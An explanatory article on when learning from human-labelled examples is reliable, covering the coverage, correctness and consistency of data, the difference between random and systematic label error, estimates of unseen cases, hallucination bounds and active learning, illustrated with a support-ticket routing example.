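# When learning from human examples is reliable: coverage, correctness and consistency of the data

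## Learning from human examples and the three conditions on the data

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which software derives a rule from examples that already have answers. For instance, a bank that wants to detect fraud can give a program several thousand past payments, each with an employee's verdict, and the program works out what separates the fraudulent payments from the legitimate ones without anyone writing the rule. The quality of the result depends on the quality of the examples. Yet *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), a study of how researchers report the origin of their training data, found that research and teaching in the field concentrate on the mathematics and often overlook how people obtain and check the examples.

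The corpus is a list of n examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). Each example pairs an input, x, with the output, y, that a person gave for it. The output may be a whole text, such as a weather forecast, or a label, which is one of a fixed set of categories. An annotator is a person who supplies or judges outputs.

A learning algorithm, or learner, starts with a large family of possible rules. For any rule h, it can count the examples on which h(x) differs from y. It adjusts the rule to reduce that count, usually with some preference for simpler rules. Its users then apply the resulting rule to inputs not in the corpus.

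The builder of the system wants something slightly different, namely the desired output, f(x): what the system ought to produce for the input x. People do not always produce it. The error rate of a corpus, η, is the share of its examples whose output is wrong:

η = (number of examples with y ≠ f(x)) / n

The learner sees only the recorded output y, never the correct output f(x). If a rule reproduces every y in the corpus, the learner counts zero errors, even though the rule is wrong on exactly the share η of examples where y differs from f(x).

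A corpus also lacks the reasons behind its examples. Reiter, Sripada and Robertson (2003), in *Acquiring Correct Knowledge for Natural Language Generation*, observed that a corpus gives "no information on why experts made the choices they made". A new employee who copies a colleague can ask why the colleague skipped a step, and may hear that there was no time that day, but software that learns from the colleague's work receives only the example with the step missing. If the people who produced the examples worked under constraints that the software does not share, the learned rule will still reflect those constraints.

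### The conditions and the two projects behind them

Reiter, Sripada and Robertson worked at the universities of Aberdeen and Edinburgh on natural language generation, the automatic writing of texts, often from non-text data. They developed their conditions after practical problems with two systems.

STOP wrote letters encouraging smokers to quit, tailored to each smoker's answers on a four-page questionnaire. Doctors do not normally write such letters, so there was no existing corpus. Health professionals wrote 30 letters for the project while explaining their thinking aloud, but the team judged these too few to learn from, especially because the writers differed so much. SumTime-Mousam wrote marine weather forecasts for offshore oil rigs from the output of a numerical weather simulation. For this system, the team had a corpus of 1,099 forecasts by professional forecasters, along with the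 data files that the forecasters had in front of them.

On the strength of both projects, Reiter and colleagues concluded that learning from a corpus works very well if three conditions hold:

- Coverage: the corpus is large, and it contains unusual and boundary cases (edge cases) as well as normal ones.
- Correctness: the outputs in the corpus are what the builders would like the software to produce.
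- Consistency: a given input generally has the same output wherever it occurs, allowing for some noise.

The correctness condition compares the corpus with what the software should produce, so a text can fail it even when the human writer did a good job. For example, a forecaster with ten minutes left may be right to send out an abbreviated text, but that text can still be a bad example for software that needs no extra time to write the full version.

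STOP met none of the three conditions, and SumTime-Mousam met only coverage. The SumTime-Mousam forecasters sometimes left out time phrases that readers needed, and because their habits differed, the first learned rules produced "5" for one wind speed and "06" for the next.

Reiter and colleagues thought the conditions probably hold for medical diagnosis and speech recognition, but they gave no measurements for either. They based the conditions on their judgement as practitioners in two projects, not on a theorem. They also did not say how much coverage is enough or how much noise a learner can tolerate. The conditions are still useful for separating faults that need different repairs.

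### What each violation looks like

Suppose a software company wants to automatically route support tickets to one of three teams. It collects ten past tickets. The table shows which team each ticket should go to.

| No. | Ticket (x) | Desired team, f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I was charged twice | Billing |
| 2 | Send me a copy of my invoice | Billing |
| 3 | Where is my refund? | Billing |
| 4 | Where is my refund, please? | Billing |
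| 5 | The app crashes when I open it | Technical |
| 6 | The page will not load | Technical |
| 7 | My report will not export | Technical |
| 8 | The app freezes | Technical |
| 9 | There is a charge I did not make and my password has changed | Security |
| 10 | Someone else has logged in to my account | Security |

The data will lack coverage if the company happens to draw its tickets from a quiet week. Tickets 9 and 10 will be absent, and two more crash reports may take their place. Every output in this corpus is still correct, and similar tickets still go to the same team. The simplest rule that fits every example is "words about money go to Billing, everything else goes to Technical". When a customer later reports a strange charge and a changed password, this rule sends the ticket to Billing because it contains the word "charge", and the report of a stolen account waits behind the invoices.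 The rule could not have sent it to Security anyway, because that label never occurred in the corpus.

Suppose tickets 9 and 10 are restored, but both arrived at night, when nobody was on duty in Security, so the clerk sensibly sent them to Technical. The corpus now covers the edge case and treats it consistently, but it is incorrect, with η = 2/10 = 0.2. Because the corpus doesn't record that nobody was on duty in Security, the learned rule will send reports of intruders to Technical even by day, when Security is fully staffed.

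Consistency can fail even when each output is acceptable on its own. Suppose Billing and Technical can both issue refunds, and the company would accept either as long as one team handles all of them. One clerk sends ticket 3 to Billing and another sends ticket 4 to Technical, though the tickets differ only by the word "please". This can lead to two results, neither of which anyone at the company wanted. A learner flexible enough to match all ten outputs will learn to send polite customers' refund requests to a different team. A learner that ignores such words can't match both tickets, so its choice of team for refunds will be close to random.

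### Random and systematic error

Two corpora with an error rate of 0.2 can be very different. Their errors may be random, falling on examples by chance without favouring one wrong answer, or systematic, repeating the same mistake on the same kind of input.

The difference is easier to see with 1,000 tickets in the same proportions, 200 of which belong to Security. If clerks accidentally pick the wrong team from the drop-down menu for one ticket in five, and pick each of the other two teams equally often, about 160 of the Security tickets will have the right label, 20 will say Billing and 20 will say Technical. A learner that chooses the most common label for each kind of ticket still recovers the desired rule. If clerks instead make no accidental errors but send every Security ticket to Technical, there are again 200 wrong labels, and η is again 0.2. But now no Security ticket has the right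 label, and collecting 10,000 tickets would only produce 2,000 with the same mistake.

Random labeling errors can do harm in a small corpus. If the corpus has only two Security tickets and each has a one-in-five chance of being mislabeled, the probability that at least one is mislabeled is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Correct examples can outweigh random errors only where there are enough of them, so the errors affect rare cases first.

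A simulation in Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* supports the distinction. They generated 3,000 artificial examples with known true labels, drawn from five possible labels. They then corrupted the labels as a careless annotator might, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the examples and tested it on the other 1,000. When the corruption was random, the network's predictions matched the true labels better than the corrupted ones, because it had largely not learned the noise. When the simulated annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. If this corruption was heavy enough, the network scored higher against the corrupted test labels than against the true ones, because the test labels contained the same mistake. The simulation was very simple, with a single input feature, and Reidsma and Carletta note that real annotation contains both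 kinds of error.

How much of the human error in real corpora is random? Probably less than the simplest models of noise assume. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a form of measurement and divide the error in a label into three parts:

error = β + ρ + σ

Here β stands for the difficulty of the item, ρ for the annotator's stable habits, and σ for passing circumstances such as fatigue or distraction. In the support office, β covers an ambiguous ticket that nearly every clerk misreads, and ρ covers the clerk who always sends refunds to Technical. Errors of both kinds repeat, so only σ behaves like the menu slips. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) similarly reports that human label errors in text corpora correlate with the wording of the input, so a model can learn them, and that models robust to artificial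 random noise were less robust to human mistakes.

The distinction between random and systematic error also matters to people who only want to count labels. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that random error mostly makes real relationships harder to detect, while systematic error can produce misleading conclusions even in large samples.

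### What "garbage in, garbage out" leaves out

The usual slogan for all this, ‘garbage in, garbage out’, predates large-scale machine learning. Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) reproduces the earliest known printed use, from an Indiana newspaper of 10 November 1957, in which an Army programmer named William D. Mellin was talking about sloppy programming rather than bad data. George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor, believed he had coined the phrase in 1958 or 1959, but it was already in print by then. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* did not identify who coined it.

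Reiter and colleagues used the slogan to warn about corpora that are small, incorrect or inconsistent. It is true but too general to give a builder much to act on. It does not distinguish a missing case from a wrong label, or scattered errors from one repeated mistake, or specify how much bad data causes problems. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) goes further, saying that the slogan understates and somewhat misrepresents the role of data, and that there is no simple answer to what makes data good for what purpose.

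The slogan also omits the standard of comparison. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse, up to 25 percent of the total. The more forum text a model had received, the more toxic its unmodified output was. But models trained with some of this text also had a clearer internal representation of toxicity. When the researchers used that representation to steer them away from toxic language, they became less toxic than models trained on clean text alone. The benefit shrank past a certain proportion, and Li and colleagues advise against going as high as 25 percent. The result concerns one trait in models of about a billion parameters, but it shows that text that is a plainly wrong example of desired output can still provide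 useful coverage of a concept, provided that a later stage of training or control supplies the desired output.

### Why the conditions still apply to language models

Language models learn in stages, each with its own examples. In pretraining, the input x is a stretch of text and the output y is the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The people who wrote the text supplied these outputs, but they were not trying to show how an assistant should behave. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) notes that a model with only this training may respond to a question with another question, because in ordinary text one question often follows another. Such a model has learned its corpus well, but the corpus does not contain the desired output for an assistant.

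Developers deal with this through fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on a smaller corpus for a particular purpose. It usually begins with demonstrations, where x is a request and y is a good answer. Preference data commonly follow, where x is a request with two candidate answers and y records which one an annotator thought better. Developers can train a separate scoring model on these judgements and use its scores to guide the language model, or they can train the language model directly on the pairs.

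Pretraining uses far more data than the later stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document a family of models whose training data are public. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The version for general conversation then learned from demonstrations for 2,152,112 requests and preference pairs for 259,922. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all the training after the base model was complete at 45 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the pretraining figure. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, describe a more recent open model trained in the same order, with 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, then fine-tuning on data chosen to address the model's weaknesses, then preference training.

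Pretraining on trillions of tokens gives a model wide coverage of language and facts, and in that respect the builder of a fine-tuning corpus starts from a far better position than the STOP team did. But volume does not make the outputs correct, and developers rely largely on the small fine-tuning corpora at the end of training to show the model which behaviour they want.

All three conditions come up in the work on Olmo 3. The examples of the model using real software tools involved only 11 functions, so Ettinger and colleagues added 200,000 simulated examples covering about 42,600 functions, because they worried the model would otherwise do badly with unfamiliar tools. They put every tool description and every call into one format, and found this crucial for stable behaviour. They also noticed that the usual methods of collecting preferences tend to favour wordy answers, which is a systematic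 error if users want short ones, so they altered their preference data to counteract it.

Many of these examples no longer come from people. For part of the Olmo 3 preference data, a large model wrote the answer marked "better" and a much smaller model wrote the one marked "worse", so no one had to compare the two. This takes little work and applies the same rule to every pair, and the labels are presumably right on average. But a label is wrong whenever the small model gives the better answer, and if that happens repeatedly on one kind of request, the error is systematic.

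## Measuring which cases the examples cover

A learner can fit every support ticket from a week with no stolen accounts and still mishandle the first report of one. Its error count won't show the problem, because it covers only the training examples. To find the gap, someone has to compare those examples with the cases the system will handle in use.

### Why the examples leave unfamiliar cases open

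Suppose the support company describes each ticket by the answers to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether it mentions money and whether it mentions a password. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of answers. If the corpus contains 20 of them, and every ticket goes to one of two teams, the examples show which team handles those 20 combinations but not which handles the other 12. That leaves 2¹² = 4,096 rules that fit every example. For each of the 12 missing combinations, half of these rules assign the ticket to one team and half to the other.

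The learner's built-in preferences, which researchers call its inductive bias, determine which of these rules it adopts. In the earlier example, a learner that preferred simple rules sent the ticket about a strange charge and a changed password to Billing. A learner that copies the most similar example might instead send it to whichever team handles forgotten passwords. Both preferences are reasonable, but neither learner has any evidence about stolen accounts.

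A model's guess about a case its examples don't cover is more reliable in some subjects than in others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) distinguishes systematic facts, which follow from rules, from arbitrary facts, which a model has to observe. A program that has learned to add can work out a sum it has never seen, but it can't work out your birthday from other people's. Most practical tasks involve both kinds of fact, so a corpus needs examples most where the right output doesn't follow from the other cases.

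In *Natural Language Generation and Machine Learning*, Ehud Reiter recalls that for many years lenders' statistical models usually rejected his credit card applications, although he had a stable job and had never missed a loan payment. He owned neither a house nor a car, and he assumes that the models couldn't handle such an unusual applicant, though he had no way to check. More broadly, he complains that researchers evaluate learned text generators on their average performance, which can look good even if the software occasionally produces something bizarre.

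### Absent cases and rare cases

A corpus provides no evidence about kinds of cases it doesn't contain. It provides some evidence about rare kinds, but a learner can ignore that evidence with little loss of accuracy. If only two of 10,000 examples are of a given kind, a rule that gets only those two wrong is still 99.98% accurate. With so few examples, a single wrong label can also spoil all the evidence about that kind.

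A kind of case can be absent simply by chance. Suppose it makes up a share p of all inputs, and the builder draws n examples at random. Each example has a probability of 1 − p of being something else, so the probability that all n are something else is

P(absent) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a case occurs once in 10,000 inputs, the chance that a corpus of 10,000 examples contains none of it is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The corpus would contain one such example on average, with a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. When the case's frequency p is small, the chance that n examples include none of it, (1 − p)ⁿ, is close to e^(−np), so reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/p examples, here 30,000. A corpus of that size would still contain only about three examples of the case on average.

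Missing one kind of case that occurs once in 10,000 inputs may not matter much, but there are often many such kinds. If there are 100, they make up 1% of all inputs together, and a corpus of 10,000 examples will miss about 37 of them.

The formula holds only if the examples are independent draws from the same stream of inputs the system will face. If customers report stolen accounts by telephone and the company builds its corpus from emails, the frequency of those reports in the source is zero, and collecting more emails will not add any.

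### Listing and counting the kinds of case

A coverage check starts with a list of the kinds of case the system will meet. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in NLG*, Reiter puts this work at the requirements stage, before anyone designs the software. He wants the list to include both the edge cases the system must handle and those it need not support. A team with a large, representative corpus can find these cases by examining it. Otherwise, the team must make an informed guess and revise it later.

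Boundary values are worth checking. Reiter's example is software that writes "Sales increased in N countries". The sentence needs different wording when N is 0 or 1, and perhaps also when N is a small number that house style spells out. Combinations are also worth checking, since a corpus may contain many tickets about disputed charges and many about changed passwords but none about both.

The next step is to count the examples of each kind and compare the counts with expected use. The expected shares should come from a source other than the corpus, such as a full year of records from every channel. Here is an invented comparison for the support company, with a corpus of 10,000 tickets:

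| Kind of ticket | Expected share of use | Expected count | Actual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing question | 38% | 3,800 | 4,100 |
| Technical fault | 55% | 5,500 | 5,790 |
| Trouble logging in | 6% | 600 | 104 |
| Stolen account | 0.9% | 90 | 6 |
| Stolen account with a disputed charge | 0.1% | 10 | 0 |

According to the absence formula, a random sample of 10,000 tickets would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance (0.999^10,000) of containing none of the kind in the last row. The zero is therefore unlikely to be chance, and the company should look for something in its collection method that excludes these tickets. The shortfalls in the two rows above also suggest a collection problem. If the expected count had been 1 rather than 10, a zero would have been very weak evidence of one.

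The counts don't have to match expected use exactly. A builder may deliberately include extra examples of stolen accounts so that the learner has enough of them. But comparing the counts with expected use will show whether a mismatch is deliberate.

### Estimating what the list has missed

A list can't include a kind of case that nobody thought of. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which builds on work by Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next input will belong to a kind not yet seen:

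P(next input is of an unseen kind) ≈ N₁ / n

Here N₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once among the n examples.

The estimate works because unseen kinds and kinds seen once depend on the frequencies in almost the same way. If a kind has frequency p, the probability that it is absent from a corpus of n examples and then turns up as the next input is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that it appears exactly once in the corpus is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing this by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The two expressions differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is almost 1 for a rare kind. Common kinds add almost nothing to either total, so the totals over all kinds are nearly equal. The builder can therefore make the estimate without knowing any of the frequencies.

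Suppose clerks read the 10,000 tickets and describe each problem in their own words instead of choosing from the list. They find 240 kinds of problem, 60 of which occur only once. The estimated share of new tickets with a kind of problem that isn't in the corpus is 60/10,000, or 0.6%. If the company receives 2,000 tickets a day, it should expect about 12 such tickets a day.

The estimate does not show what those tickets will be about. It also depends on how finely the clerks divide the problems. If they treat every different wording as a new kind, almost every ticket will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. If they use three broad headings, it will be zero. Removing repeated tickets from the corpus before making the estimate also invalidates it, because kinds that were common may then appear only once. The estimate describes further draws from the same source, so one based on tickets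 from a quiet week applies only to quiet weeks.

### Why a learner may need to memorise rare examples

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that keeping a learner from fitting isolated examples, such as an edge case that appears only once in the corpus, can greatly reduce its accuracy. Traditional advice is to prevent such fitting because isolated examples may be noise.

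Feldman defines memorisation by comparing two training runs, one with the example and one without it. If the learner predicts the example's label correctly 95% of the time when trained with the example and 10% of the time when trained without it, its memorisation score for that label is 0.85. He counts a label as memorised if the score exceeds some fixed value, such as 0.5.

His argument concerns long-tailed data, which has a few common kinds and a great many rare ones. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species from many angles and in many settings. In a corpus of n such photographs, some kinds will appear only once. A kind that appears once may have a true frequency of around 1/n, in which case memorising its label will help with later photographs of the same kind, or it may be so rare that the learner will probably never meet it again. The learner can't tell which from a single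 example. In a long-tailed distribution, kinds with a frequency of around 1/n together make up a considerable share of all inputs, so to get the best accuracy a learner has to memorise the examples it has seen once, including many that will turn out to be useless.

Feldman turned this into a lower bound on the error:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the learner gets wrong)

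τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once in the examples. He calculated it for 50,000 kinds and n = 50,000 examples, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In this case τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples belong to kinds seen once. With ten equally common labels, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a learner that fails to fit the once-seen examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

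Most of the 15% comes from missing coverage. The Good-Turing estimate is that 17% of new inputs will belong to unseen kinds. A blind guess among ten labels is wrong nine times out of ten, so guessing on those inputs would produce errors on about 15% of all new inputs. Only new examples can reduce this figure, although memorising can recover the 7 points.

As supporting evidence, Feldman cites models trained under differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any single example can affect the result. One such model reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% for the same model without the guarantee. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 98% with the guarantee and 99.2% without it. Privacy methods also add noise to the training, so the gap isn't due solely to lost memorisation.

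The argument assumes that the learner can't work out the label of a rare kind of example from the other kinds. If a general rule also covers the rare cases, the learner has less need to memorise them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, accepts the theory but considers it unclear how far it extends to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

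Feldman also showed that his categories may differ from a builder's. The categories that matter for the learner depend on how it represents its inputs, and may not match anything a person would list. A count by human categories can therefore look complete while the examples still miss categories that matter for the learner.

### Facts seen once and facts that language models invent

Poor coverage can lead a language model to hallucinate, which means producing a plausible but false statement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower limit on how often this happens from the number of facts that appear once in the training data. It extends a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". The result also appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

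The theorem concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of every other question. "I don't know" also counts as valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

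err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance in the sampling. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the share of training examples to which the model gives a probability above a certain threshold with the same share of texts it generates. In a well-calibrated model, the two shares are nearly equal.

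Kalai and colleagues give the example of a corpus in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, and expect a base model (one that has had only pretraining) to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full formula gives a slightly lower bound of 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%, with 100 million examples and perfect calibration. With 10,000 examples, the sampling term alone is about 0.9, so the bound falls below zero, which any error rate satisfies. At a singleton rate of 20%, the bound is positive only above roughly 300,000 examples. The theorem is therefore useful for pretraining but not for a typical hand-made corpus.

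The intuition comes from Good and Turing. If 20% of the examples are facts that appear only once, about 20% of further questions from the same source will be about facts missing from the corpus. A model that imitates the source will answer these questions with dates as confidently as the source does, but it will nearly always be wrong because there are 365 dates to choose from.

The proof relies on a simpler task, telling valid statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues mix equal numbers of valid statements and random errors, and say the model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/E. They show that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its rate of mistakes on this task, minus corrections for calibration and for the number of valid answers. The model can't tell true from false for birthdays it has never seen, so it makes mistakes on about half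 of them. Doubling that rate gives about 100%, so nearly every birthday it states for these people will be wrong.

The theorem unrealistically assumes that the training data contain no errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher where these assumptions fail. Error rates can be lower, however, when a model is not calibrated. A program that answers from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else makes no errors. The theorem allows this because the program is badly calibrated, as measured by δ. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can decline to answer. The theorem's limit applies to pretraining alone and does not bind a finished assistant.

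A low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy either. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that books and articles are usually mentioned many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other publications. Few of them should therefore be singletons, yet language models have been notorious for inventing references. This is consistent with the singleton rate being a lower limit on errors, but it means that something else causes these errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store such records poorly. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) similarly traces invented facts to limited memory. If the memory available for each fact is the constraint, a model can get a fact wrong even though the corpus contains it, and better coverage won't be enough.

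Calibration may not be the right condition. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examined the 2024 version of the theorem, in which a "fact" is any statement the source could produce and all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. One form of that theorem weakens as the corpus grows and eventually gives no limit, which left open the possibility that enough data would prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava proved limits that don't weaken in this way. They also replaced calibration with a simpler condition called innovation, which is the probability that the model gives to statements outside its training data. In their setting, a model that hallucinates must be innovating, and one that innovates will very probably hallucinate. Giving up calibration therefore doesn't help unless the model also stops producing new statements.

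In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film records at a time and varied how often each record appeared. As the share of facts that appeared exactly once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. The relationship also held when they fine-tuned four small language models on synthetic biographies.

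Miao and Kearns then reduced the errors without adding any facts. In one small model, where about 28% of the facts appeared once in training, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training, and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. But in two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%. They think repetition makes a model favour facts it has already learned well. That would make its free writing more accurate, but the model still couldn't give a birthday it hadn't learned. The experiments used only small models and highly structured facts, so the numbers may not carry over to current systems.

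### Two systems that met people their makers had not covered

Poor coverage can also cause hand-written rules to fail, as the letter-writing system STOP shows. Reiter and colleagues based most of its rules about content and wording on the 30 think-aloud letters. These covered only 24 smokers' questionnaires, because six of the questionnaires went to two experts each. If the 24 were a random sample, a type of smoker that makes up 5% of the population had a 29% chance of being absent, and one that makes up 2% had a 62% chance.

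When the team showed letters to smokers, many of the rules worked well, but the letters were not tailored enough to what was unusual about each person. None of the experts' letters had gone into the medical details of smoking, so STOP left those details out, but a few smokers said they wanted them. The letters' encouraging tone suited most people, though some said a more "brutal" approach would have worked better on them. Reiter and colleagues concluded that most smokers were probably atypical in some way. Their attempt to get corrections from smokers also had a coverage problem, since most of the comments came from educated and articulate people such as university students.

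In a clinical trial, 857 smokers received STOP letters, which were no more effective than untailored letters. The trial can't show how much of this result was due to coverage. The team also probably made at least one mistake unrelated to coverage. It withheld practical advice on quitting from smokers who did not yet intend to quit, partly because a psychological theory recommended this.

Overall accuracy figures for face analysis software concealed large differences between groups. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classified faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by gender and by lighter or darker skin. Overall accuracy ranged from about 88% to 94%, but error rates were 0 to 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and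 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru could not inspect the companies' training data, so they did not prove that missing examples caused the errors. But they found that about 80% and 86% of the people in two existing public collections of faces were lighter-skinned. A company that tested its product on such a collection could easily have missed the problem.

In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used about 18 million photographs to test 189 algorithms that decide whether photographs show the same person. When the algorithms compared two photographs, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as frequent for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. NIST did not investigate the causes, but training on more Asian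 faces could explain this result.

### How much coverage a system needs

No corpus covers everything, so a builder has to decide which gaps to accept. Reiter suggests starting from the reliability target. If the system only has to work in 80% of cases, its builders may be able to ignore edge cases. If the target is 99%, they have to do a lot of work on edge cases, and at 99.99%, edge cases take up almost all the effort.

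The right target depends on the use. It should be higher for medical decision support than for news summaries, and higher for a system that sends text directly to readers than for one whose drafts a person will edit. Components need higher targets than the whole system. If a system has ten components and fails whenever any of them fails, each must be 99.9% reliable for the system to reach 99%, since 0.999¹⁰ is about 0.99.

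The reliability target also determines how large a corpus must be to measure coverage. If only one kind of case appears exactly once in a corpus of 10,000 examples, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next case is of an unseen kind is 0.01%. A 99.99% target allows only 0.01% error, which leaves no room for mistakes on familiar cases. A builder with that target needs a much larger corpus to measure the gaps and many more test cases to confirm the result.

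However, a percentage target counts all errors equally. If 1% of tickets are about stolen accounts, the support company can reach 99% accuracy while sending all of those tickets to the wrong team. It needs a separate target for them, and enough examples to tell whether the system meets it.

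## Adding the cases that are missing

The support company expected 90 tickets about stolen accounts but had only 6, and none that combined a stolen account with a disputed charge. It can collect more examples, have someone invent them, write a rule by hand, or pass such tickets to a person. The best choice depends mainly on how rare the case is and whether anyone can describe it in advance.

### Collecting more examples

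If the company collects tickets at random, it doesn't need to know what is missing, and every kind of case keeps its true proportion. But to find k examples of a kind with frequency p, the company has to label about k/p tickets. The table shows how long it takes to find 200 examples of a kind if a clerk needs 30 seconds per ticket.

| Kind of ticket | Share of use | Tickets to label | Clerk hours |
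|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble logging in | 6% | 3,333 | 28 |
| Stolen account | 0.9% | 22,222 | 185 |
| Stolen account with a disputed charge | 0.1% | 200,000 | 1,667 |

At 2,000 tickets a day, the last row would use up every ticket for 100 days.

Kanganis and Keith (2025) faced this problem in *Op-Fed* with transcripts of the committee that sets US interest rates. They wanted sentences in which a speaker takes a side on monetary policy, but found only 15 (7.5%) in a random sample of 200.

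Collecting the rare kind on purpose takes much less work. The company could ask the Security team for its closed cases, or search old tickets for the word "hacked". But that search would miss customers who write "someone is using my login". Kanganis and Keith make the same criticism of an earlier dataset on the same committee, whose makers had filtered the texts with keywords such as "inflation".

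### Correcting the base rate

Deliberate collection also makes the rare kind look more common than it is. Suppose stolen accounts make up 1% of real tickets, but the company collects enough of them to fill 20% of its corpus. The sentence "I can't get into my account" appears in half of the stolen-account tickets and in 5% of the others. Among the tickets in the corpus that contain this sentence, the share about stolen accounts is

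(0.20 × 0.5) / (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 71%

Among real tickets it is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 9%

A learner trained on this corpus will therefore treat the sentence as a probable sign of theft, although about ten in eleven of these customers have some other problem.

The usual correction is to weight each example by the real share of its kind divided by that kind's share of the corpus. A stolen-account ticket gets a weight of 0.01/0.20 = 0.05, and any other ticket gets 0.99/0.80 = 1.24. With these weights, the estimate returns to 9%. The extra examples are still useful. In a corpus of 10,000, the finding that half of the stolen-account tickets contain the sentence is now based on 2,000 tickets instead of 100, which cuts its typical sampling error from 5 percentage points to about 1.

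Weights correct the proportion of each kind of ticket, but not the selection of examples within a kind. If the company found all its stolen-account tickets by searching for "hacked", weighting them can't add the tickets that don't contain that word. Weights may also have little effect on a model flexible enough to fit every training example, since it has no training errors left to weight. In that case, the company can adjust the model's output probabilities instead.

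The company may still want Security to see these tickets, because a missed theft is worse than a false alarm. If it is 20 times worse, Security should get every ticket with a probability of theft above 1/21, or about 5%, which includes these tickets at 9%. It is better to choose this threshold directly than to let it depend on a distorted base rate.

### Letting the model choose what people label

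In active learning, people label a small sample, and a model trained on it scores a large pool of unlabelled inputs. People then label the inputs for which its predictions are least certain, the builder retrains the model, and the cycle repeats.

Kanganis and Keith used this method on a pool of 280,975 sentences. Their model only had to recognise whether a sentence expressed an opinion, since a speaker can't take a side on interest rates without expressing one. In the resulting set of 1,044 sentences, both opinions and the rarer statements about monetary policy were about twice as common as under random sampling.

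Gains in accuracy are often smaller. In one comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), accuracy at the end of labelling was 61.9% with random selection, 63.4% with selection of the least certain cases, and 64.6% with BADGE, a method that also favours variety. BADGE was as accurate halfway through labelling as random selection was three-quarters of the way through, so it needed about a third fewer labels to reach that accuracy. *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (2025), a benchmark of selection methods for text, concludes that their success depends on the quality of the text's numerical representation.

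Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no gain from active selection in the preference training of language models. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on pairs of answers selected either at random or by an uncertainty-based method (active selection), with other models as judges. The judges did not consistently prefer the results of active selection, which made each cycle take about 20 times as long. Active selection did help one fragile model with 2 billion parameters. When this model was trained for harmlessness, its scores on general benchmarks fell by about 10 or 12 percentage points with random selection, depending on the judge, but almost not at all with active selection.

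Oh and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model's own answers are already varied enough for random selection to work well. But they measured average quality on two general collections of requests, so their result doesn't show whether active selection would find a rare kind of request sooner than random selection.

Active learning can miss cases where the model is confident but wrong. A model trained without any examples of stolen accounts may assign a 99% probability that a ticket about a strange charge belongs to Billing, so that ticket will never be sent to a person for labelling. Methods that select inputs unlike the labelled ones offer some protection.

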